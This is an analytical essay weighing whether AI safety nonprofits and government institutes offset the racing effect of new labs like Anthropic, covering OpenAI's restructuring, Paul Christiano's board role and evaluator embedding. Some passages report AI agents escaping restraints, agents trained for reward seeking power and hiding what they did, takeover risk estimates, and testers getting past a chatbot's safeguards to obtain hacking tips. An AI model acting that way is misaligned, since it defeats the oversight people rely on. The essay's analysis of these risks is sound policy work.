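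SB 53 does not protect many of the people and conversations that the signers wanted it to cover. An engineer who discovers a danger outside their own job may not qualify for protection. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not reports to journalists or nonprofits such as METR. This could matter in cases like that of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed this autumn, who say they were fired over their dealings with outside safety organizations.

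### The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. The new company would run the business, while the charity that had controlled OpenAI since its founding would own shares in the company and support causes such as health care and education.

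Former staff tried to stop this through the courts and through state officials. On April 11, 2025, Goldman reported that twelve former employees wanted to support Elon Musk's case against the company (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). Less than two weeks later, nine former employees joined a group of more than 30 people in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). One of the letter's organizers, Page Hedley, had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018.

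They wrote to the attorneys general because a charity has no shareholders who can sue when its directors betray its purpose. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's intended beneficiaries. OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

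In the letter, the group, which called itself Not For Private Gain (2025), argued that building AGI was only a means to this purpose. It said that no amount of money would serve the purpose better than control of a leading AI company, so the charity could not properly sell that control. The signers also quoted Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress, where he described the charity's control and the cap on investors' profits as safeguards for the mission. They asked the attorneys general to stop the plan and to make OpenAI explain why these safeguards had become obstacles a year later.

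On May 5 OpenAI said the charity would keep control after all. The two attorneys general let a revised restructuring go ahead in October 2025, after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with what came before.

| Safeguard | Before | December 2024 plan | October 2025 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
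| Charity controls the company | Yes, including its management | No | It appoints directors, can remove them, and must approve safety decisions |
| Charity governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No |
| Cap on investors' profits | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing and help a safer project near AGI | Yes | Not by default | Yes, but not in the company's legal charter |
| Charity's share of the company | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold within 15 years |

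The promise to help a safer project is weaker than it looks in the table. OpenAI must publish the 2018 charter that contains the promise, but the promise is not in the company's legally binding certificate of incorporation.

It's hard to say how much of this the former employees achieved. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024, six months before the letter, and says she and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, prompted the change of plan. Other groups were campaigning too, and Musk was suing. But the former staff probably helped. They gave the attorneys general a detailed legal argument, and OpenAI changed its plan 12 days after Goldman reported on their letter. If no one had intervened and OpenAI had kept its original plan, there would have been no charity board with power over the company's models for Christiano to join.

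Hedley and his co-authors called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to the charity's mission. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought it was better than he had expected, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. The biggest weakness was that the charity and the company had nearly the same directors, so the charity's power to fire the company's directors was worth little because its directors would have to fire themselves. Only Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was on the charity's board but not the company's.

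### What the safety committee can do

Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations to the board (OpenAI, 2024). By the time of the settlement, it had much more power and belonged to the charity's board.

The California Attorney General's (2025) agreement with OpenAI effectively gives the committee a right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. In these decisions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. If the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could in principle take the charity's directors to court.

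A model can be dangerous before it is released. Under the agreement, the committee oversees safety practices in both developing and deploying models, but the strongest measure listed is halting a release. It is unclear whether the committee could also stop a training run, or stop OpenAI from using a model for its own research. The answer may be in a board document from September 2024, which was not public when Not For Private Gain assessed the settlement.

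The settlement also gave OpenAI a year, until late October 2026, to have a second director who served only on the charity's board. OpenAI announced Christiano's appointment on September 9, seven weeks before the deadline. Axios reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to meet the requirement. OpenAI could also have met it by taking an existing director off the company's board, or by choosing a less outspoken critic of the industry.

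### Why Christiano joined, and how worried he is

In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the world to judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

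Christiano's argument for urgency starts with the same feedback loop as Kokotajlo's forecast, in which AI systems take over AI research and build systems that are better at it. OpenAI has predicted that its systems might be able to do all of this research within 18 months, while Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. If the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and limited computing power, he thinks the first six months of the loop could bring more algorithmic progress than the past nine years or so. Meanwhile, companies train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which may give the agents reason to seek power and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents suggest that this danger is more than theoretical.

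He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs and not the output of a model. If no such loss occurs in the first year, the estimates imply a risk of about 11% over the following two.

By November he sounded more alarmed. He gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Field (2026) in *‘Sock puppets’*. He also said developers should probably slow down immediately, by which he meant "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models" until better safeguards exist, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

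The following week, in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano said the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

His estimate probably rose from the September figure of 4%, since he told Patel that hundreds of new mathematical results from AI systems and METR's findings about Anthropic had affected his view, but how far it rose is unclear. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) treats his answer as an estimate of 10%, which would be two and a half times the September figure. But he was choosing between 1% and 10%, and 4% was already closer to 10% in proportional terms.

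He bases his proposal for a pause on computer security. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic to take most of their work on algorithms. If a company later found its AI too dangerous to develop further, it might be unable to stop safely, because an adversary could already have stolen the technology and continued developing it. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, until they fix their security, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly 6 to 12. He admitted that few people share this view. A company would lose less by accepting the proposal if its rivals accepted it too. He thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

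### Authority or cover

Christiano has more formal power over a frontier company than anyone at METR, AVERI or the government institutes. Those organizations can warn OpenAI that a model is dangerous, but his committee can block its release. As a director he can also see confidential evidence, and the charity can remove the company's directors. Two months after joining, he publicly called for AI companies to stop work that is central to OpenAI's business, although he said he was speaking as a private citizen.

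Critics doubted the charity's power long before Christiano arrived. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Not For Private Gain warned that the committee could end up approving decisions without real scrutiny unless OpenAI gave it full-time staff and outside experts, since part-time directors cannot keep track of thousands of employees. Christiano himself also runs ARC. The charity has a right to extra shares if the company's value rises tenfold, which gives its directors a financial reason to favor speed.

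OpenAI gains from the appointment even if Christiano changes nothing. The Foundation's announcement called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, when people were asking how OpenAI's agents had escaped their restraints. Kolter had not yet commented publicly on those incidents, according to a TechCrunch report that InternetUA carried in Ukrainian. A respected critic's presence on the board can reassure the public even about decisions he opposed, because confidentiality may stop him from saying how he voted.

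He could still resign. OpenAI's leaders know that a public resignation by someone who had seen the evidence would hurt the company far more than an outsider's criticism. That threat gives him some influence even if the rest of the committee disagrees with him, and it is strongest when he has a specific objection and OpenAI has not yet acted. It weakens if he keeps staying on after decisions he thinks are wrong.

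Christiano asked people to judge OpenAI by results they can verify, and by that test his seat has not yet made a visible difference. There is no public sign that the committee has stopped or delayed a release, before or after he joined. It approved Astra, the model OpenAI released the week before his appointment. He has served for less than three months, though, and the committee may have demanded safeguards privately.

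## How safety organizations might speed up the AI race

Some critics think Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board may lend the company credibility, and that the same problem exists across AI safety. In their view, people who want to make AI less dangerous often end up helping the companies that build it. If they are right, a nonprofit's safety work has to outweigh its own contribution to the race before it does any net good.

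### METR's graph as a scoreboard

METR's graph of time horizons could speed up AI development in two ways. Investors who see a steep, steady trend may put in more money, which pays for more chips and larger training runs. Companies may also treat the trend as a target. Chipmakers partly did this with Moore's law, the prediction that computer chips would improve at a steady rate, because they expected to fall behind if they progressed more slowly than it predicted.

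The clearest example of an investor using the graph is *2026*, a January 2026 essay for founders by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. It cites METR's data and calls the performance of AI agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on". Assuming a seven-month doubling time, it projects that agents will reliably do a day's work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037, and it encourages founders to make more ambitious plans. Foundation Capital's *Software, meet your new user* also prints a METR chart, and describes the gap between what models can do and what large companies use them for as an opportunity for founders.

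There is less direct evidence about the AI companies. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, says that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time-horizon scores, but it does not quote anyone at either company saying so. In an online discussion, an employee of a frontier company said that the company had its own reasons to care about long tasks, unrelated to METR's benchmark. No government official appears to have publicly cited the graph as a reason to build faster.

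None of this shows how much the graph influenced investment. Sequoia's essay relies at least as much on the agents themselves, particularly Claude Code, and an investor who had never heard of METR could have reached the same conclusion by using them. Sequoia also went well beyond what METR claims. METR's best-known figures are for a 50% success rate, which is far from reliable. The same month, METR called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because its tasks are self-contained, while most jobs that take people months require collaboration. The journalist Derek Thompson reports that Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, said people were "reading too much into the graph".

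In explaining how it decides what to tell the public, METR (2025) says that it puts accuracy ahead of influence, and that it wishes it had made clearer in places that its time horizons cover only software tasks that a computer can score. Clearer caveats can prevent misunderstandings, but an investor who understands the time-horizon graph may still decide to spend more on AI. METR's explanation does not discuss that possibility.

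Christiano discussed the risk of speeding up the AI race in 2023, when METR was still part of ARC. He guessed that the benefits of sharing information about what models can do were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress. He argued that companies take too few precautions when they underestimate their models, and that governments respond mostly to capabilities they know about.

Christiano also thought that some of the lost time would be regained later, because early investment uses up the easy improvements. He guessed that speeding up AI agents by one day now would slow later progress by half a day. He valued a day at that later stage about twice as much, because researchers could then study systems that were close to being dangerous, so the loss and the gain would cancel out. If only a tenth of a day were regained, the world would lose the equivalent of 0.8 days for every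 day of speedup. Christiano thought anything from zero to 0.9 days was reasonable.

This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. It depends on progress slowing later, once the easy improvements are gone. METR's study of Anthropic found that progress was accelerating instead, with no bottleneck that would stop it.

METR's better defence is that the public learns more from its graph than the companies do. One of its researchers, speaking personally, pointed out that the companies already openly aim for AI that improves itself, while most of the public does not realize this might be possible within a few years. If the graph's main effect were to speed up AI, the researcher would expect companies to ask METR how to make their models better agents and to publish roadmaps with time-horizon targets. METR also tries to discourage competition by not publishing a leaderboard and not coloring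 the graph by company.

Whether publicity is dangerous also depends on the kind of race. In one game-theoretic model, hiding capabilities is more dangerous than revealing them when extra investment gives a company only a moderate advantage, but revealing them is more dangerous when extra investment is very likely to decide the winner. The AI race could come to fit the second case if automated research lets the leading company pull far ahead, and METR would then have more reason to hold back details.

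The graph has probably sped up investment slightly so far, by giving investors a good argument for something they already wanted to do. That harm is small compared with the effect of a new frontier company, which trains competing models itself.

### Whether outside testing makes continued scaling look responsible

If a company publishes a safety policy and invites outsiders to test its models, officials and the public may assume that someone competent is watching and would raise the alarm. They then feel less need for binding rules, and the company keeps training more capable models.

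Critics have worried that safety organizations might speed up the AI race since Barnes's team proposed responsible scaling policies in September 2023. The following month, Siméon Campos, who founded the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, argued that the name made scaling sound responsible and suggested "voluntary safety commitments" instead. Christiano replied that an enforced worldwide pause would reduce risk further, but that good company policies could still reduce it a great deal and make effective regulation more likely.

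An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has since made a broader case against testing. Drugmakers must show a drug is safe before selling it, but AI companies can usually carry on until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. Testers often admit they can't prove a model safe, so this arrangement favors the companies whenever the evidence is unclear. The adviser also thinks testing has taken money and talented people away from campaigning for laws.

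After more than two years, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which supports the critics. Anyone who had opposed stricter laws because of that promise had relied on something Anthropic could withdraw at will.

The argument returned in September 2026, when Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic. Within days, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that presenting METR as a meaningful check was suspicious enough to look like an attempt to evade oversight. Auditors who have lived with or dated the people they audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR might have to recuse itself under that standard. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees.

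AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organizations, takes a position between Amodei's and Gyges's. It asks every frontier company to embed evaluators but sets conditions for taking the results seriously. The evaluators must have full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Each company should use several organizations and let them say where they disagree. Evaluators should also disclose what access they had and on what terms, so that readers can tell a thorough investigation from a superficial one.

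On September 12, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, a weaker promise, and did not mention his pledge. The terms of access matter because a company can get credit for a generous pledge and deliver less two months later. Outsiders noticed the difference in this case because the pledge was public.

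Defenders of embedding reply that the alternative is usually no outside view at all. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Anthropic argues that publishing some information relevant to its safety work would help malicious actors or competitors, but that evaluators can see this information and publish their conclusions. Apollo is now one of OpenAI's assessors, so it benefits from the practice it recommends. But its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.

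Campaigners have also used evaluators' findings to argue for laws. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* argues that Congress should make outside evaluation compulsory. It cites METR's report on AI agents inside four companies, including METR's statement that it knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of what its agents do. Testing has evidently not stopped states from legislating, since California, New York and Illinois all passed laws that build on company safety frameworks or outside audits.

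These examples are better evidence against the claim that testing prevents regulation than against the complaint about the burden of proof. California still lets companies set their own danger thresholds. Defenders of testing note that American drug regulation also began with weaker rules and took decades to become strict, but companies may build superintelligence long before AI regulation becomes that strict.

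The criticism that outside testing lends legitimacy to AI companies is the hardest to dismiss. The harm depends on how much people overestimate the testing. METR has tried to correct them by publicly rejecting the idea that it officially oversees the companies and would tell everyone if something really concerning were happening. The companies have less reason than METR to correct that impression.

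### Forecasts of a race with China

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, describes a race for superintelligence between the United States and China, and its readers could help start one. If they believe that superintelligence will arrive soon, that it will make one country dominant and that China is only months behind, going faster may seem like the obvious response. *AI 2027* also argues that rushed AI systems could turn against whoever builds them. This is a reason not to go faster, because neither country benefits from winning a race to build something it can't control. The danger is that readers will believe the predicted dates and the rivalry but not the warning about losing control.

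Vice President Vance may be one such reader, since his answer about pausing AI development depended on whether China would pause too. The committee in the story keeps its dangerous model running for much the same reason. But American officials had worried about Chinese AI long before the story came out. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, so Vance would probably have given a similar answer without reading the story.

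There is better evidence that an earlier warning had this effect. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about AI catastrophe, had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky is one of Altman's fiercest critics, which may have influenced what Altman wrote, but the effect he described is plausible. Arguing that a technology could end the world implies that it would be extremely powerful, and some listeners will want to build it first.

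*AI 2027* presents its story as a prediction and recommends neither of its endings. Later proposals for slowing down, in *AI 2040* and Kokotajlo's Senate testimony, make the intent behind it clear, but readers of *AI 2027* may never see them. The story also shows China stealing an American model, which may make readers less willing to trust China with an agreement to slow down.

If the story were causing the race it describes, there should be some evidence of it in China. Chinese media cover the project's forecasts, yet the government has not merged the country's AI projects, which the story predicted would happen by mid-2026. American companies are moving fast, but they have commercial reasons unrelated to the story. It is plausible that warnings about AI in general speed up the race, but there is little evidence that this forecast has done so.

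### Christiano's work on human feedback

Another criticism concerns Christiano's work at OpenAI before he left in January 2021. ARC, METR and the government institutes did not exist yet, so the criticism does not apply to them.

A language model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Critics say reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned such models into products people would pay for, which attracted investment and sped up the race.

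Christiano started the project at OpenAI in 2017, and his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use feedback from real people from the start. Irving's team then applied the method to language models and finished its first project in 2019. Christiano took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for products, where colleagues began to use it. He had left OpenAI almost two years before it released ChatGPT in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

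In 2023 Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, but not among the top 10. He estimated he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He thought others would have developed RLHF anyway, and that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that researchers needed a working basic alignment method before they could make much progress on harder problems.

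One critic replied that ChatGPT alone had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano thought the convenient chat window mattered more than RLHF. He said people had not realized how good language models had become, and that they would have found out by the time OpenAI released GPT-4.

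The two disagreed less about the money than they had thought. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be 2–5% of it. Christiano was willing to accept that and estimated that the extra money might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought each extra dollar would speed up AGI 3 to 5 times as much as the average dollar spent on AI, which would make the total speedup roughly 3 to 10 weeks. But that estimate covers ChatGPT as a whole, and Christiano was responsible for only part of one of the methods behind it.

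They still disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had released two similar models in 2022, one trained on examples of good answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement, though OpenAI may also have changed other things. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic considered it commercially unusable. This is weak evidence that RLHF mattered, because outsiders only guessed that Microsoft had not used it.

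If other people would soon have developed RLHF without Christiano, as he argues in his defence, then the safety benefits of his work were smaller too. He answered that doing something sooner, or differently, can still matter, and that people have to compare the size of the benefits and the harms. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured either. His work probably sped up AI by between a few days and a few weeks, and the lower figure is his own estimate.

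### Staff who leave the companies

Safety organizations can also slow the race by hiring people away from frontier companies. In September 2026, Joe Benton left Anthropic and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind, both to join METR. METR is small enough that two experienced researchers make a noticeable difference to it.

Losing researchers to safety organizations makes almost no difference to the companies' speed. Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers in 2025 for each one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7, according to figures from the data company Zeki reported by Fortune (2026). Most people who leave one frontier company go to work on AI at another. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

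Benton and Engels were also safety researchers, so their departures did little to slow the work of making models more capable and somewhat weakened the companies' own safety efforts. The moves lower risk only if the two can do more for safety from outside. An employee can sometimes fix a problem before anyone else hears about it, while a METR researcher can publish a finding that the company would rather not discuss. Benton's knowledge of Anthropic could be especially useful to the METR team working there, although METR would have to disclose his former job if he helped review the company.

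## Whether the nonprofits and institutes offset the new labs' effect on the race

Benton's move to METR hardly slowed Anthropic, which is responsible for most of the effect the safety organizations would have to offset. Other spin-out labs, such as Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, also compete, but there is far more evidence about Anthropic. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. In *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call this the largest initial public offering ever.

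### How much Anthropic added to the race

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The usual argument for building frontier models to do this is the one in OpenAI's charter, that only a company at the cutting edge can influence the outcome. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frontier safety policies within eight months of Anthropic's. Anthropic also ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 ranking of AI companies' safety, though with only a C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index but no AI firm earns above* (2026).

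One argument that Anthropic sped up AI development is that it competes with OpenAI for customers. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by its standards. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to several unpopular Claude models and to OpenAI's impressive Astra. If a better rival model can slow a company's growth that much within months, every company has a reason to release sooner and test less, and Anthropic puts OpenAI under the same pressure. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, which probably leads suppliers to build more chips and data centers than they otherwise would.

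A broad group of critics made a related charge the day before the shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and concludes that it is "not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists CAIS's complaints: Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, has dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The statement's more than 1,000 signatories include two former OpenAI researchers, Gretchen Krueger and Geoffrey Irving. Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, presumably the alignment nonprofit he left UK AISI to found.

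The signatures show how widely people distrust Anthropic, but they don't measure its effect on the race. One signer, Guillaume Verdon, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, so he presumably objects more to Anthropic's power than to its speed. The organizers write that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and they single out Anthropic for its image as a safety company. Max Tegmark signed although he chairs the institute that ranked Anthropic first on safety. His positions are consistent, because a company can be safer than its rivals and still be unsafe.

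Measuring Anthropic's effect on the race requires knowing what would have happened without it. Google, Meta and xAI would still have competed with OpenAI. Anthropic's founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it faster. Some of Anthropic's investors would have backed its rivals instead. But one company has less reason to hurry than two companies with the same people and money split between them. Anthropic has therefore probably sped up AI development, though nobody appears to have carefully estimated by how much.

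### The difference in scale

The safety organizations' budgets are tiny by comparison. METR's operating budget was about $8.2 million in 2025, according to *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile on the nonprofit data site Impala. The largest of the group, the UK's AI Security Institute, puts its funding at £66 million a year, or about $88 million.

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 11% implies costs of about $15 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

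| Organization | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 6 | No current public figure |
| METR | 27 technical and 6 operations staff, plus leadership and policy staff | About $8.2 million in 2025 |
| AVERI | 14 planned at launch | About $6.5 million a year planned |
| AI Futures Project | A handful | No current public figure |
| CAISI | Less than a third of UK AISI's | About $10 million from Congress in 2026 |
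| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | About $88 million a year |
| Anthropic | No reliable current figure | About $15 billion in three months |
| OpenAI | About 1,700 in 2024 | $34 billion in 2025 |

METR, AVERI, CAISI and UK AISI have a combined budget of about $113 million a year. Anthropic spent that much every 17 hours or so in the third quarter. METR's budget is growing, since donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. But even if METR spent all of that in one year, the four organizations' combined budget would cover little more than a day of Anthropic's spending. The gap may widen. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in that year.

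These figures are a poor measure of the balance of risk, because finding a problem costs far less than building a model. UK AISI's testers took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. They then reported the problem to OpenAI so the company could fix it.

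Kokotajlo had no organization behind him when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, and OpenAI changed them. His refusal may also have affected Anthropic. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic concealed similar clauses in its own severance agreements and dropped them only after people criticized OpenAI's.

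Size matters more for hiring. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder writes that METR competes directly with AI companies for staff, and that fundraising limits its growth because those companies' pay is rising rapidly. Most UK AISI staff can earn no more than £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. The spin-out labs also bid for these people, so they make safety work more expensive as well as adding to the race.

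### A simple account with invented numbers

Most of these organizations lower risk by changing someone else's choice, such as whether a company releases a model, stops a training run or fixes its security. For each channel, the expected reduction in risk is:

reduction = chance × cut × share

The chance is the probability that the work changes a decisive choice. The cut is how many percentage points that change takes off the risk of a permanent loss of control. The share is the part of the change that would not have happened without these people. The work offsets the spin-out labs' effect on the race if, in total, it lowers the risk by at least as much as the labs raise it.

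The numbers below are invented, but the hopeful ones for ARC are chosen to give Christiano's own estimate of 0.4 points. Government testing has a low share in both columns because the two institutes would exist without Christiano, Irving or Leung.

| Channel | Hopeful: chance × cut × share | Sceptical: chance × cut × share |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's theory | 10% × 4 × 100% = 0.40 | 1% × 2 × 100% = 0.020 |
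| METR's tests and company reviews | 20% × 3 × 50% = 0.30 | 2% × 2 × 40% = 0.016 |
| Government testing | 20% × 2 × 20% = 0.08 | 2% × 1 × 10% = 0.002 |
| Forecasts | 10% × 2 × 50% = 0.10 | 1% × 1 × 40% = 0.004 |
| Audits and OpenAI's safety committee | 10% × 4 × 50% = 0.20 | 1% × 2 × 40% = 0.008 |
| **Total reduction** | **1.08 points** | **0.05 points** |
| **Rise in risk from the race** | **0.50 points** | **2.00 points** |

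The work makes up for twice the damage from the race with the hopeful numbers, and one-fortieth of it with the sceptical ones. To see which kind of input matters most, one can start from the hopeful column and replace one kind at a time with its sceptical values.

| Input made sceptical | Total reduction | Rise from the race | Offset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Share | 0.92 | 0.50 | Yes |
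| Cut | 0.59 | 0.50 | Barely |
| Rise from the race | 1.08 | 2.00 | No |
| Chance | 0.11 | 0.50 | No |

The chance of changing a decisive choice has the largest effect because it differs tenfold between the two columns. That range is a guess, and it is wide because the evidence is mixed. Outsiders have got companies to fix security flaws and safeguards, and METR has publicly corrected weak arguments in Anthropic's reports. But there is no public case of these organizations' findings making a frontier company stop a training run or withhold a model. The US government took Anthropic's models off the market in June, but CAISI had little influence on how that episode ended. A single documented case would justify an estimate well above 2%.

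The size of the race effect can also reverse the result. If Anthropic's founders would have sped up OpenAI just as much by staying, the rise in risk might be close to zero, and even the sceptical total of 0.05 points could offset it. So someone who thinks Anthropic changed little can believe in an offset without having a high opinion of METR.

The account may make the outside work look better than it is in two ways. It leaves out any speedup that safety work causes, for instance by giving investors a graph of AI progress. It can also count the same success more than once. If METR's findings, Kokotajlo's forecasts and an audit all helped bring about one pause, and each got half the credit, the table would count one and a half pauses.

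### When one side depends on the other

METR needs companies' consent to study their unreleased models, and Anthropic has consented more than any other company. METR says its assessment of AI agents inside four companies also used incidents the companies had reported to it privately. Some of METR's effect on risk would therefore disappear if Anthropic did not exist.

Suppose that half of METR's 0.30 points in the hopeful column depend on Anthropic's cooperation. The table below uses the same invented numbers to compare four worlds. Each figure is the change in risk, in percentage points, compared with a world that has neither Anthropic nor the outside organizations.

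| | No outside organizations | Outside organizations |
|---|---|---|
| No Anthropic | 0 | −0.93 |
| Anthropic | +0.50 | −0.58 |

Without Anthropic, the outside organizations lower risk by 0.93 points instead of 1.08. Anthropic's presence raises risk by 0.50 points if nobody studies it, but by only 0.35 if METR and the others do. The 0.15-point difference requires both METR's work and Anthropic's openness. An observer could credit it to either one, but crediting it to both would count it twice.

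The nonprofits could also add to the labs' effect on the race. CAIS says Anthropic uses its safety reputation to court investors. If METR's presence makes that reputation more convincing, METR helps Anthropic raise money and move faster. There is no evidence that METR's reviews brought in any of the $81 billion, and a company whose revenue grew 45% in three months would have attracted investors anyway. Still, the possibility is a reason to give METR less credit for offsetting the labs' effect.

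Anthropic's founders will still influence how long the company cooperates with METR. Under the share structure described in its registration statement, they hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, while its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Outside investors who dislike METR's access would therefore have trouble forcing the company to end it, but the founders could turn against it themselves. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. The step that would lower risk most therefore depends partly on Anthropic's rivals.

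### Four views of the balance

No prominent figure appears to claim outright that the nonprofits and institutes make up for the new labs' effect on the race. Irving comes close to parts of that view in *Reflections on AISI*, where he credits UK AISI with doing "a tremendous amount to sharpen the conversation" about AI risk in governments. He also thinks independent groups might find the alignment strategies that work. But he writes that technical safety research is moving too slowly, and he has since signed the statement against Anthropic. It is reasonable to believe the nonprofits and institutes offset the labs' effect if one thinks Anthropic added little to the race or that outsiders will soon change a major decision, but so far there is no strong evidence for either.

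Others worry that the outside work is too small and too slow. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that the speed of AI compared with governments keeps her up at night. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney said governments are "losing pace every day". Neither was talking specifically about offsetting Anthropic, but their concern applies because METR's findings suggest that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed.

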